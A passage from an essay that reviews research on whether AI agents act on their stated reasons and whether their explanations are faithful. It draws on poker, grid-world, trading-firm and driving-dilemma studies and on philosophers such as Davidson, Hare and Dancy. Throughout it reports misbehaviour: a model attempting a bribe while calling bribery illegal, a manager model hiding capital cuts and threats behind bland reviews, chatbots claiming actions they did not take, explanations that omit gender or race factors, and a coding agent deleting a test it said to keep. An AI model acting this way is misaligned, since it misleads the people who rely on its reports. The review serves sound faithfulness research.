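If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167, so a player who wins more than one time in six profits in the long run by calling. The simulator estimated equity by playing out each situation 500 times. Its reference action was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was at least 0.05 above them, and call in between. Wang uses this rule as a fixed benchmark and doesn't claim it is the best way to play.

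In one test of whether models carry out their decisions, they were prompted to reason step by step, write the decision on its own line and then give the move in a format the simulator could execute. The move contradicted the decision line in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. However, DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote the line in only 62% of its responses.

Wang also tried to find the decisions without using that line, with a simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. By this method, Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%, but nearly all of this inconsistency came from errors in extracting the decisions. When a response mentioned two moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the program often picked the wrong one. It found no decision at all in about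 half of Haiku's responses.

One would also expect low figures from this set-up, because the decision line came just before the move, in the same response and the same words. A coding agent, by contrast, may have to carry out a decision forty steps after writing it down.

### From the odds to the decision

Wang tested whether models' decisions followed from their reasons by having them write four labelled lines, giving their equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. In one response, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it wrote was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Its equity was far above the raising threshold of 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05), but it wrote "call" as its decision, explaining that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." Haiku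 then called, so comparing only its stated decision with its move would not have revealed the inconsistency.

Over 150 hands, Haiku made 1,928 decisions with readable labels, and 62.1% of them matched the reference action. Of those that didn't match, 653 had all four lines intact. Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 in 37.8% of these, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), Haiku's numbers were reasonable, but its decision didn't follow from them under the rule.

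Haiku was too cautious in all but one of those 218 decisions, calling, checking (passing without betting) or folding when the rule implied a raise. Its equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold, so these were not close decisions. Wang argues that a model that was just bad at comparing numbers would have erred in both directions. But a model can be too bold only when the rule doesn't imply a raise, so the argument depends on how often that happened. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, and the rule implies a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning.

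A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that Haiku could do the comparison. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Nearly all the remaining misapplications were still cautious. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, only 8.4% of errors were misapplications, while 51.5% came from bad equity estimates and 40.1% were close calls.

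Models have shown similar caution in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models would list a correct cancer treatment in their reasoning, then ask for more information instead of committing to it. Since a wrong treatment is far worse than another consultation, some of that caution may be sensible.

Haiku was less clearly violating a rule of its own. Wang says the agent restated the rule, but the prompt dictated it word for word. Haiku may have repeated it without asserting it, as Robin did when reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet. The reason Haiku gave in its own words was that the hand was weak against several opponents, and calling follows from that. A good player might also reject a rule that says to raise with almost anything whenever checking is free. On this reading, the instruction to apply the rule mechanically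 worked by making Haiku more obedient rather than by making its reasoning more valid.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

The poker study took a model's reasons from what it wrote. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* also estimates a model's beliefs and values from its activations and choices. In this study, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it saw the whole map, but not its earlier moves.

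To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from the activations where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together the probes give a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. To estimate values, the researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from choices to preferences. It assigns each state a value $g(s)$ so that the moves the model tends to make lead to states with high values. If move $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap is

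$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. It is zero when the model chooses the best move given those beliefs.

Across 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. A clearer idea of its location doesn't explain the improvement, because the probes located the agent exactly in 34.8% of test cases before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves into line with its beliefs and values, even as the beliefs became vaguer.

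But the estimated values are unreliable. They are inferred from the model's own moves, so if the model consistently walked into dead ends, the estimates would rate dead ends highly. An interpretationist faces the same problem when inferring preferences from behaviour. The estimates also predict the moves poorly. On held-out states, the value model predicted 29.2% of moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of moves made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore reflect better estimates of the values rather than better decisions.

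Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used games with stated payoffs, so they did not have to infer values. Three open-weight models repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own belief about the opponent, as decoded from its activations. The pattern was similar for the beliefs that models reported when asked. However, the prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason from belief to action.

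Room to reason before acting can make a large difference. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. For one Qwen3 model, the share of cases where it judged correctly but acted wrongly was 42.58 percentage points higher than the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For the version that reasons first, the difference was 1.96 points.

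The grid-world researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to name a move. They counted its preference as settled once it stopped changing. Across 1,276 decisions, the median preference settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model changed its preferred move six times on average before that. In 753 decisions the text clearly announced a choice, and in all but one the preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The model wasn't necessarily certain when its preference settled, because settling can be identified only in retrospect. Even when it gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it switched at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

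The reasoning text affected the choice. When the researchers gave the model the opening of its reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move that went with the transplanted text and only 13% to 17% on the move it had originally made. They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct. This changed its preferred move every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or above. Pushing the activations towards a target move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

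So the written reasoning can cause the action, as Davidson would require of a reason. But the sentence that changed the model's preference gave no grounds for the move it recommended. A model that goes up because its text includes "up is correct" is responding to the text, but not necessarily to a reason for going up.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Other researchers have measured a "say-do gap" in agents, but they count very different things as saying and doing.

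Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, first asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then chose what to do in a workplace scenario, and chose again after someone pushed back. Every initial answer expressed a strong commitment to policy, but the models broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the initial answers all made the same commitment, the rate of mismatch between answers and actions equals the rate of rule-breaking, and the answers do not distinguish the models.

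In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) looked for models that used a software tool harmfully in the same session in which they refused or raised an ethical objection. In one case, the model Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. Across 30 models, such objections accompanied 8.57% of 16,822 substantive tool calls. The rate was zero for several models and 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout.

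Another model, acting as judge, assigned these labels, and it was not very reliable. When one of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases by hand, a third of those the judge had labelled as say-do gaps were something else, and the judge had missed other gaps. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives an estimated say-do gap rate of 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. The judge also read the model's final text together with all its tool calls, so some objections may have come after the harmful call. If a model writes "this was wrong" only after paying a bribe, it is criticising what it did rather than acting against its own objection.

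In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan, then checked whether they carried out its steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the task, agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs, and less often when the plan was long. An agent that departs from its plan is inconsistent if it still endorses that plan, but not if it has changed the plan, for example because it met a locked door.

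*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put models in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer. Each week the model explained its order in writing, and the researchers checked whether the explanation named hidden problems such as a congested port. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. But 24% to 34% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis ended in a shortage.

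A shortage doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored its diagnosis, because it may result from an order placed weeks earlier. Shortages were less common in weeks when a model missed the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. The models' written explanations are better evidence. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested. It then declined to order more stock because 104 units were already on their way, although many of them were stuck behind that port. It acted as it had decided, but its diagnosis undermined the decision.

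The main problem in the next study was what the model left out. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which a manager model reviewed two traders and divided capital between them. Only 224 of the 1,080 reviews had a clear direction in both tone and change in capital. In 31.7% of those, the manager praised a trader whose capital it cut or criticized a trader whose capital it raised, compared with the 42.7% expected if tone and capital were unrelated. When the firm's founder attached consequences to poor performance, the manager divided the capital more unequally, yet a search for fixed phrases found threats to take capital away in only 0.3% of its messages. The search missed at least three threats of dismissal. Someone who read only a bland review wouldn't learn of a large cut, even though the review didn't contradict it.

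Reasoning before acting does not always make a model's actions match its stated values more closely. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values their advice should encourage in a given situation, then compared the answers with the values expressed in the advice. When the models reasoned before advising, the match got worse for three and better for Gemini-3-Flash. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random answers score about 0.3, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42. One explanation is that reasoning about a particular person's problem brings up considerations that the general question did not.

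### Acting against one's own judgement

People show *weakness of will* when they intentionally do one thing while judging that something else they could do would be better. In one of Davidson's examples, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He considers everything and concludes that it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that someone who says they ought to do something now, but doesn't do it, either can't do it or doesn't sincerely accept that they ought to. Davidson thought the judgement could be perfectly sincere and the fault could lie in the action. In his example, a man concludes, in the light of all his reasons, that he should stay in bed, but gets up because he acts on only some of those reasons.

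Suppose the coding agent writes, "On balance, it would be better to keep the login test," and deletes the test anyway. The deletion doesn't make the statement false, because the statement is about what would be good for the project. If the agent had stated an intention, such as "I'm going to keep the login test," the mistake would again lie in what it did, as Anscombe said of the shopper. But if it had said it was *acting on* its judgement that the test should stay, the deletion would count against that statement, which would be a false claim about its motive.

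Many agents fail to do what they said because they were unable to, not because of weakness of will. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct algorithm for a problem but fail to follow it when asked to solve the problem themselves. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that run only when a user writes to them. Such a chatbot cannot keep that promise, so its mistake is making it. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made empty promises or claimed to have done things they hadn't in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

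Haiku's cautious poker isn't weakness of will either, if its final judgement was that calling was better. On three moves in the grid world, the model walked into a wall and correctly reported that the way was blocked. These moves look more like weakness of will, but the researchers obtained the reports by questioning the model separately, so it may not have used that information when it chose its moves.

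The attempted bribe is a better candidate, because the objection and the action belong to the same session. Hare might still say that the objection was only words the model had learned to produce. Researchers could test this by removing the objection from the context before the model acts. If the model then attempted the bribe just as often, the objection probably had no effect. If it attempted the bribe more often, the objection had been restraining it somewhat, but something else outweighed the objection in the original session. This second result would be much closer to what Davidson describes.

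*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that an agent built to correct itself should not always give up a belief it judges unjustified. In the paper's example, an agent has correctly worked out that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable reviewer finds no particular error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but goes on believing it. Even if it is irrational to do both, the agent should not necessarily drop the belief, because the warning happens to be mistaken in this case. The process that sustains the belief may also be responding to signs of sound reasoning that the agent can't use when it assesses itself.

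Agolli adds that rewarding agreement won't solve the problem, since an agent can reach agreement by making either side worse. The same seems true of actions, since a coding agent rewarded when its judgements match its deletions could learn to delete only what it judges redundant, or to call a test redundant whenever it is about to delete it. For beliefs, Agolli suggests treating a negative assessment as a reason to investigate further or delay acting, but not as an automatic veto. Likewise, an agent that has just written that the login test should stay could reread the test before issuing the delete command.

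## Whether a stated reason holds in similar cases

If the agent says it removed the login test because it was a duplicate but leaves another duplicated test alone, its explanation starts to look doubtful. This assumes that anyone who acts on a reason is committed to giving it weight in other cases that are similar in the relevant ways.

### Hare on like cases

R. M. Hare defended a version of this assumption for moral judgements and called it *universalisability*. LeMasters's *Hare on Universalizability* traces the argument to a point about the meaning of words. Someone who calls one thing red is committed to calling anything else red if it is like the first in the relevant respects, because the rules for using "red" are general. Moral judgements also describe things, since an action is wrong because of its other features. So anyone who calls an action wrong is committed to calling any action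 with those features wrong.

In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. If B says "I ought to have A imprisoned, because he won't pay me", he is committed to saying that C ought to have B imprisoned too. B can't sincerely accept that, so he has to give up his judgement or find a relevant difference between the two debts. The fact that he is B is not a relevant difference. He could say that A gambled the money away, but only if he would let gambling count against himself if he had done it.

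The commitment can be narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "Always tell the truth", although it covers fewer cases. Similarly, the coding agent might be committed only to removing slow, duplicated tests that no company policy protects.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected that some moral judgements aren't universal. A pacifist can think he ought to stay out of a war without criticising those who fight. This objection matters less for the programmer, who is comparing two decisions by the same agent. Don Locke complained that Hare's principle amounts to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. Perhaps it does, but the programmer can still use it to ask the agent how the two tests differed.

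A speaker can also avoid the commitment by not giving a reason. In *Extract 6*, from Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), a man has to say why he chose one set of effects over another. He might say that he just felt like it and might choose differently another time, or he might name the effects he was seeking and avoiding. Only the second answer gives others grounds for expectations about his next choice.

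### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy denies that a consideration that favours an action in one case has to favour it in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls this view the *holism of reasons*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The drug reverses what the red look supports, rather than adding a stronger reason on the other side. Similarly, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against the law.

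Dancy also distinguishes reasons from *enabling conditions*. Having promised to do something is a reason to do it only if nobody forced the promise, but the absence of force isn't itself a reason to do it. Duplication might work like this for the coding agent. Under the bank's two-test rule for logins, duplication may be a good reason to remove a search test but no reason to remove a login test. An agent that deleted a duplicate search test and kept a duplicate login test could still be right that duplication was its reason for the deletion. It wouldn't need to mention the bank's rule, since the lack of a similar rule for search tests isn't why it deleted one.

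Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate. He finds it hard to see how some reasons could vary. For example, he thinks that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an action. Someone who agrees might say that duplication matters only because it wastes time, and that wasting time always counts against a test. But the reason the agent gave was "because it duplicated another one", and that reason can count differently in different cases even if it depends on a constant one.

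### When a mismatch counts against the reason

Hare and Dancy agree that if someone is right to treat two cases differently, the cases must differ in some relevant way. It is less clear whether they must be able to say what the difference is. Hare asks people to produce a principle that separates the cases, or at least to admit that there is one. According to the encyclopedia, particularists such as Dancy might ask only for some reason for the different treatment, and some people wouldn't ask even for that.

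The programmer should ask what the difference is. Any two tests differ in some way, so an agent that could appeal to an unknown difference could never be shown wrong. A single mismatch is therefore decisive evidence against the stated reason only if nobody can name a relevant difference between the cases. Even then, it counts only against the claim that this reason settled the first decision, since something else may have outweighed duplication the second time.

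The programmer also has to check any difference the agent cites. Suppose the agent says it kept a duplicated payments test because payments are sensitive. The programmer can duplicate another payments test and a page footer test. If the agent keeps the payments duplicate and deletes the footer duplicate, its behavior fits that reason. If it deletes both and offers a new exception, the programmer can no longer use its explanations to predict what it will do.

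One mismatch could also be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between samples. Researchers therefore use thousands of cases and measure whether explanations help an observer on average.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then find a real patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age. A second model, the *predictor*, sees both patients and the first model's answer about the first patient, and guesses what the first model will say about the new one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the question about the new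 patient, which shows whether the guesses were right.

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 90% to 95%, they have removed half the errors, but a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. To allow for this, the researchers divide the improvement by the room there was for it. They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

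It is 1 if explanations make every guess right, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make the guesses worse. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347.$$

In 1,000 guesses, this would mean about 180 mistakes instead of 275.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of original and changed cases from seven datasets, which covered three diseases, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. They averaged the results over five predictors. Overall, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors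 worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

A model that gives inconsistent answers can't get a perfect score. The researchers sampled many answers from Qwen3-32B and calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would score 77.8%. The model scored 35.6%, so this inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

The gain also shrank when the researchers allowed the changed cases to differ in more features. This is to be expected on Dancy's view, since each added difference could stop the stated reason from applying. But an explanation of one case may also be less informative about a less similar one.

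Without explanations, the predictors often guessed that the answer would change when it didn't, and part of the gain came from correcting this error. For the predictor gpt-oss-20b, explanations reduced the error from 35.4% to 18.2% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Any confident defence of the original answer might have the same effect, whether or not it gave the model's real reason. The two strongest predictors made this error less often without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

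### Explanations by other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation was special by replacing it with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary, an entry-level job and less than two years at her company would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time there, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education.

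In the changed case, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's.

Models' own explanations did slightly better on average than other models' explanations in all five families, with an advantage ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. So explanations from models that had no access to how GPT-5 reached its answer provided nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Presumably the models weigh medical and financial facts in similar ways, so a sensible explanation of one model's answer often fits another's.

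Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the same training could make a model tend both to write about how long people stay in their jobs and to base its answers on that, without the model using any information about its earlier decision.

The researchers also counted *highly misleading* explanations, after which all five predictors guessed wrong. These ranged from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. "Misleading" is a little strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

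Some explanations clearly left out something important. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive manager earned over $50,000 in 1994, and gave her job as the main reason. When the woman was Black and divorced, with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered, but a reader of the explanation had no reason to expect either to. This case doesn't seem typical of the income questions, where misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education did.

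### The driving dilemma

The most striking mismatch involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills its four passengers: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it kills four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. It wrote that four people would die either way, that swerving would create a new hazard for people outside the car, and that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving". It added that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when crossing illegally. Mayne and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's reason as a principle of not taking active measures. That phrase comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which made the same choice for much the same reason.

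The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing ahead would kill four women in the car and swerving would kill four men on the crossing. Both models chose to swerve.

All the reasons GPT-5.2 had given for continuing ahead still applied. The numbers were equal, and swerving still meant steering into pedestrians. The only difference it could cite was gender. Hare's argument doesn't rule this out, since being a woman is a general feature and not a matter of who someone is. But citing it would show that the first explanation was incomplete, because if sparing women was a reason to swerve in the second case, it was presumably also an unstated reason to continue ahead in the first.

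The reluctance to swerve could still have been *one* of the model's reasons. In the first case, it favored the same choice as sparing the women did. In the second case the two conflicted, and the model spared the women. The reluctance may also have played no part in either case. A third case, with four men in the car and four men on the crossing, would help to separate these possibilities. If the model reliably continued ahead, the reluctance would be having some effect even when the two groups didn't differ in gender.

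Each model answered each version only once, so the switches may be partly due to chance. This is less likely because two models switched in the same way, but the researchers chose this example from about a thousand dilemmas.

In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing "arbitrarily", because it had to choose, and that gender should be irrelevant. Like the first answer in Hare's example, this gives no basis for predicting what the model would do in a changed case. If the choice was arbitrary, the model could pick either option there. A single answer can't confirm or refute that the choice was arbitrary, so the researchers suggest asking the model many times and comparing how often it gives each answer.

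### Reasons inferred from many choices

Researchers can also estimate a model's reason for a choice from its other choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on every attribute. The model named its choice first, then gave its reason by naming the single most important attribute. The models did this with and without extended reasoning.

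For each model and topic, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. If $p$ is the probability of choosing option A over option B, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$, $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute, and $\beta_0$ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. The attribute with the largest contribution $\beta_f d_f$ to the predicted choice is the inferred *driver*. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2, so safety is the driver, even though the model generally cares more about efficacy.

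The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The models' choices were therefore fairly systematic, but the models named the attribute inferred to have driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute that the researchers had planted, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

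Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. The stated attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. If safety contributed 2 and efficacy 1.9, for example, naming efficacy would hardly misdescribe the choice.

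The researchers also tested the inferred drivers by removing attributes from the problem. In 314 cases where the driver and the stated attribute differed, removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time and removing the stated attribute changed it 36.0% of the time, so the inferred driver was the better guide. The 36.0% figure is weak evidence that the stated attribute often mattered, because some of those choices would probably have changed anyway. Across the whole study, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the researchers only asked again or changed the order of the options or attributes.

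The formula gives each attribute a fixed weight, whatever the other attributes are, and a follower of Dancy might object to this. Freedman and Toni also tried a version in which an attribute's effect could depend on the others, and it predicted the choices no better (80.6%). So the simple formula seems adequate for these problems, though 400 problems provide little evidence about each combination of attributes. Choices about real code may fit the formula less well, because they don't come with four ranked attributes.

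The term "superficial belief" in the title comes from a view of belief close to Dennett's. On such a view, an interpreter would consider both the model's choices, which the formula summarizes, and its words, but here the two often suggest different priorities. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have such beliefs only in a weak sense, limited to decisions of this kind.

### Edits that should change the answer

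A model can also predict its own answer in a changed case. A clinician might ask what would have led it to call a patient healthy, and it might answer that lower blood pressure would have been enough. The clinician can check this prediction, called a *counterfactual self-explanation*, by giving the model the same case with lower blood pressure and seeing whether it calls the patient healthy.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how one sentence related logically to another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible so that its answer would change, for example by replacing "gripping" with "tedious" in a review. The model classified the edited text, and the researchers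 measured faithfulness by how often the answer changed.

A model doesn't need much self-knowledge to make an edit that changes its answer. If it can write a plainly negative review, it will probably also classify that review as negative, and so will most other models. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, so the models mostly weren't writing new reviews, but replacing one strong word may be enough to change the answer. It would help to test whether a model's own edits change its answers more often than other models' edits do, as Mayne and colleagues did for explanations.

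In one version, the models first identified the main evidence for their answer and then edited that evidence. Their edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often. This suggests that a model can cite evidence that seems sensible to people even when editing that evidence doesn't change its answer.

### Larger models

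The studies disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.87) between model size and how often an edit changed the answer. That rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

Mayne and colleagues found a clear trend with model size only in the Qwen 3 family, where the gain rose from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. In the Gemma 3 family, the gain was 17.5% for the 1B model and 36.5% for the 4B model, slightly more than for the 12B and 27B models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a gain of 28.4%, below the 33.8% of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning also made little difference. The researchers suggest that size matters up to a modest threshold and makes little difference beyond it.

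In Freedman and Toni's study, GPT-5-mini's stated attribute matched the inferred driver more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano's did. This held in all six comparisons, which covered three topics with and without extended reasoning, although the study didn't specifically test model size. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the same two models scored almost equally, at 34.3% and 32.8%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the range of model sizes. Kalyvas and colleagues included models as small as 1B, and very small models did badly in both studies. An increase of 12 points per doubling also can't continue indefinitely, because going from 1B to 70B takes about six doublings and no model can change its answer more than 100% of the time.

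The rest may come from what the studies measure. To edit successfully, a model has to understand the text, find the words that matter and write a convincing replacement, and larger models are better at all three. The prediction test depends less on these skills. Once a model can write a clear explanation, further improvement depends on naming the considerations that determine its answers in similar cases, and a larger model may decide in ways that are harder to explain in a paragraph.

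## Whether the reason existed before the model was asked for it

The programmer asked for a reason only after the agent had deleted the login test. The agent may have deleted the test because of the duplication, or it may have come up with that reason only when asked. Its reply would read the same in either case.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output never reflects how the model produced that output. The argument can be set out in steps:

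1. An after-the-fact explanation is one more output, which the model produces by predicting tokens.
2. The model produces it from a context that already contains the action.
3. That context is enough for a plausible explanation, whatever led to the action.
4. So the explanation need not report anything that came before the action.
5. If the model has no access to information about how it produced the action, its explanation cannot reflect that process.
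6. The model has no such access.
7. So the model cannot explain its own actions.

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, but they show only that an explanation *may* be invented. The stronger conclusion depends on step 6, for which Sarkar offers little beyond evidence that models often explain themselves badly. A model could have some access to its earlier processing, possibly through the attention mechanism, and still explain itself badly.

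Sarkar also sets a high standard for explanations, which should refer to explanatory reasons, things like the training data, parameters or activations behind an output. As Sarkar notes, people rarely mention neurology when they explain themselves, and their explanations still serve everyday purposes. The agent's reply could fall short of this standard and still name the consideration the agent acted on.

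Sarkar calls models' explanations "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe. A chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, and offer arguments for and against its answer. The coding agent would give the programmer normative reasons for and against deleting the test, without presenting any as its motive.

### A secret choice

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) used a guessing game to test what models report. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, saw ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The experimenter's software wrote "DONE" for the model, so the text up to that point was the same in every run, and the same text puts a model in the same internal state. The model therefore could not have secretly chosen option 3 in one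 run and option 7 in another. When Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten, although they should have clustered on one if the model had settled on the same option in every run.

In another version, the prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. In a third version, random sampling picked an option that stayed in the conversation, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

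Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When sampling had picked it, the explanations fitted whichever option had come up. In a control, the prompt named option 8 and added that the model had chosen it because it was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason back. (Shkolnikov describes these results without giving figures.)

In the control, the models recovered a reason that existed beforehand, so models don't always invent their reasons. But they also gave a reason for picking one option over the others when no such reason had existed before the random draw.

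The models in the control could read the reason in the prompt, so the control doesn't show whether a model can report a reason it never wrote down. If the coding agent had written "the login test duplicates another one, so I'll remove it" before the deletion, it could repeat that afterwards, but the programmer could read the same line in the log.

Deleting a test also differs from picking a number because there is usually some reason to delete one, but sampling can affect that decision too. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models often gave the true answer a higher probability. A delete command could likewise be sampled despite having a low probability. The agent might have been inclined to keep the login test, in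 which case no reason would explain why it deleted the test that time.

### Stockings and swapped answers

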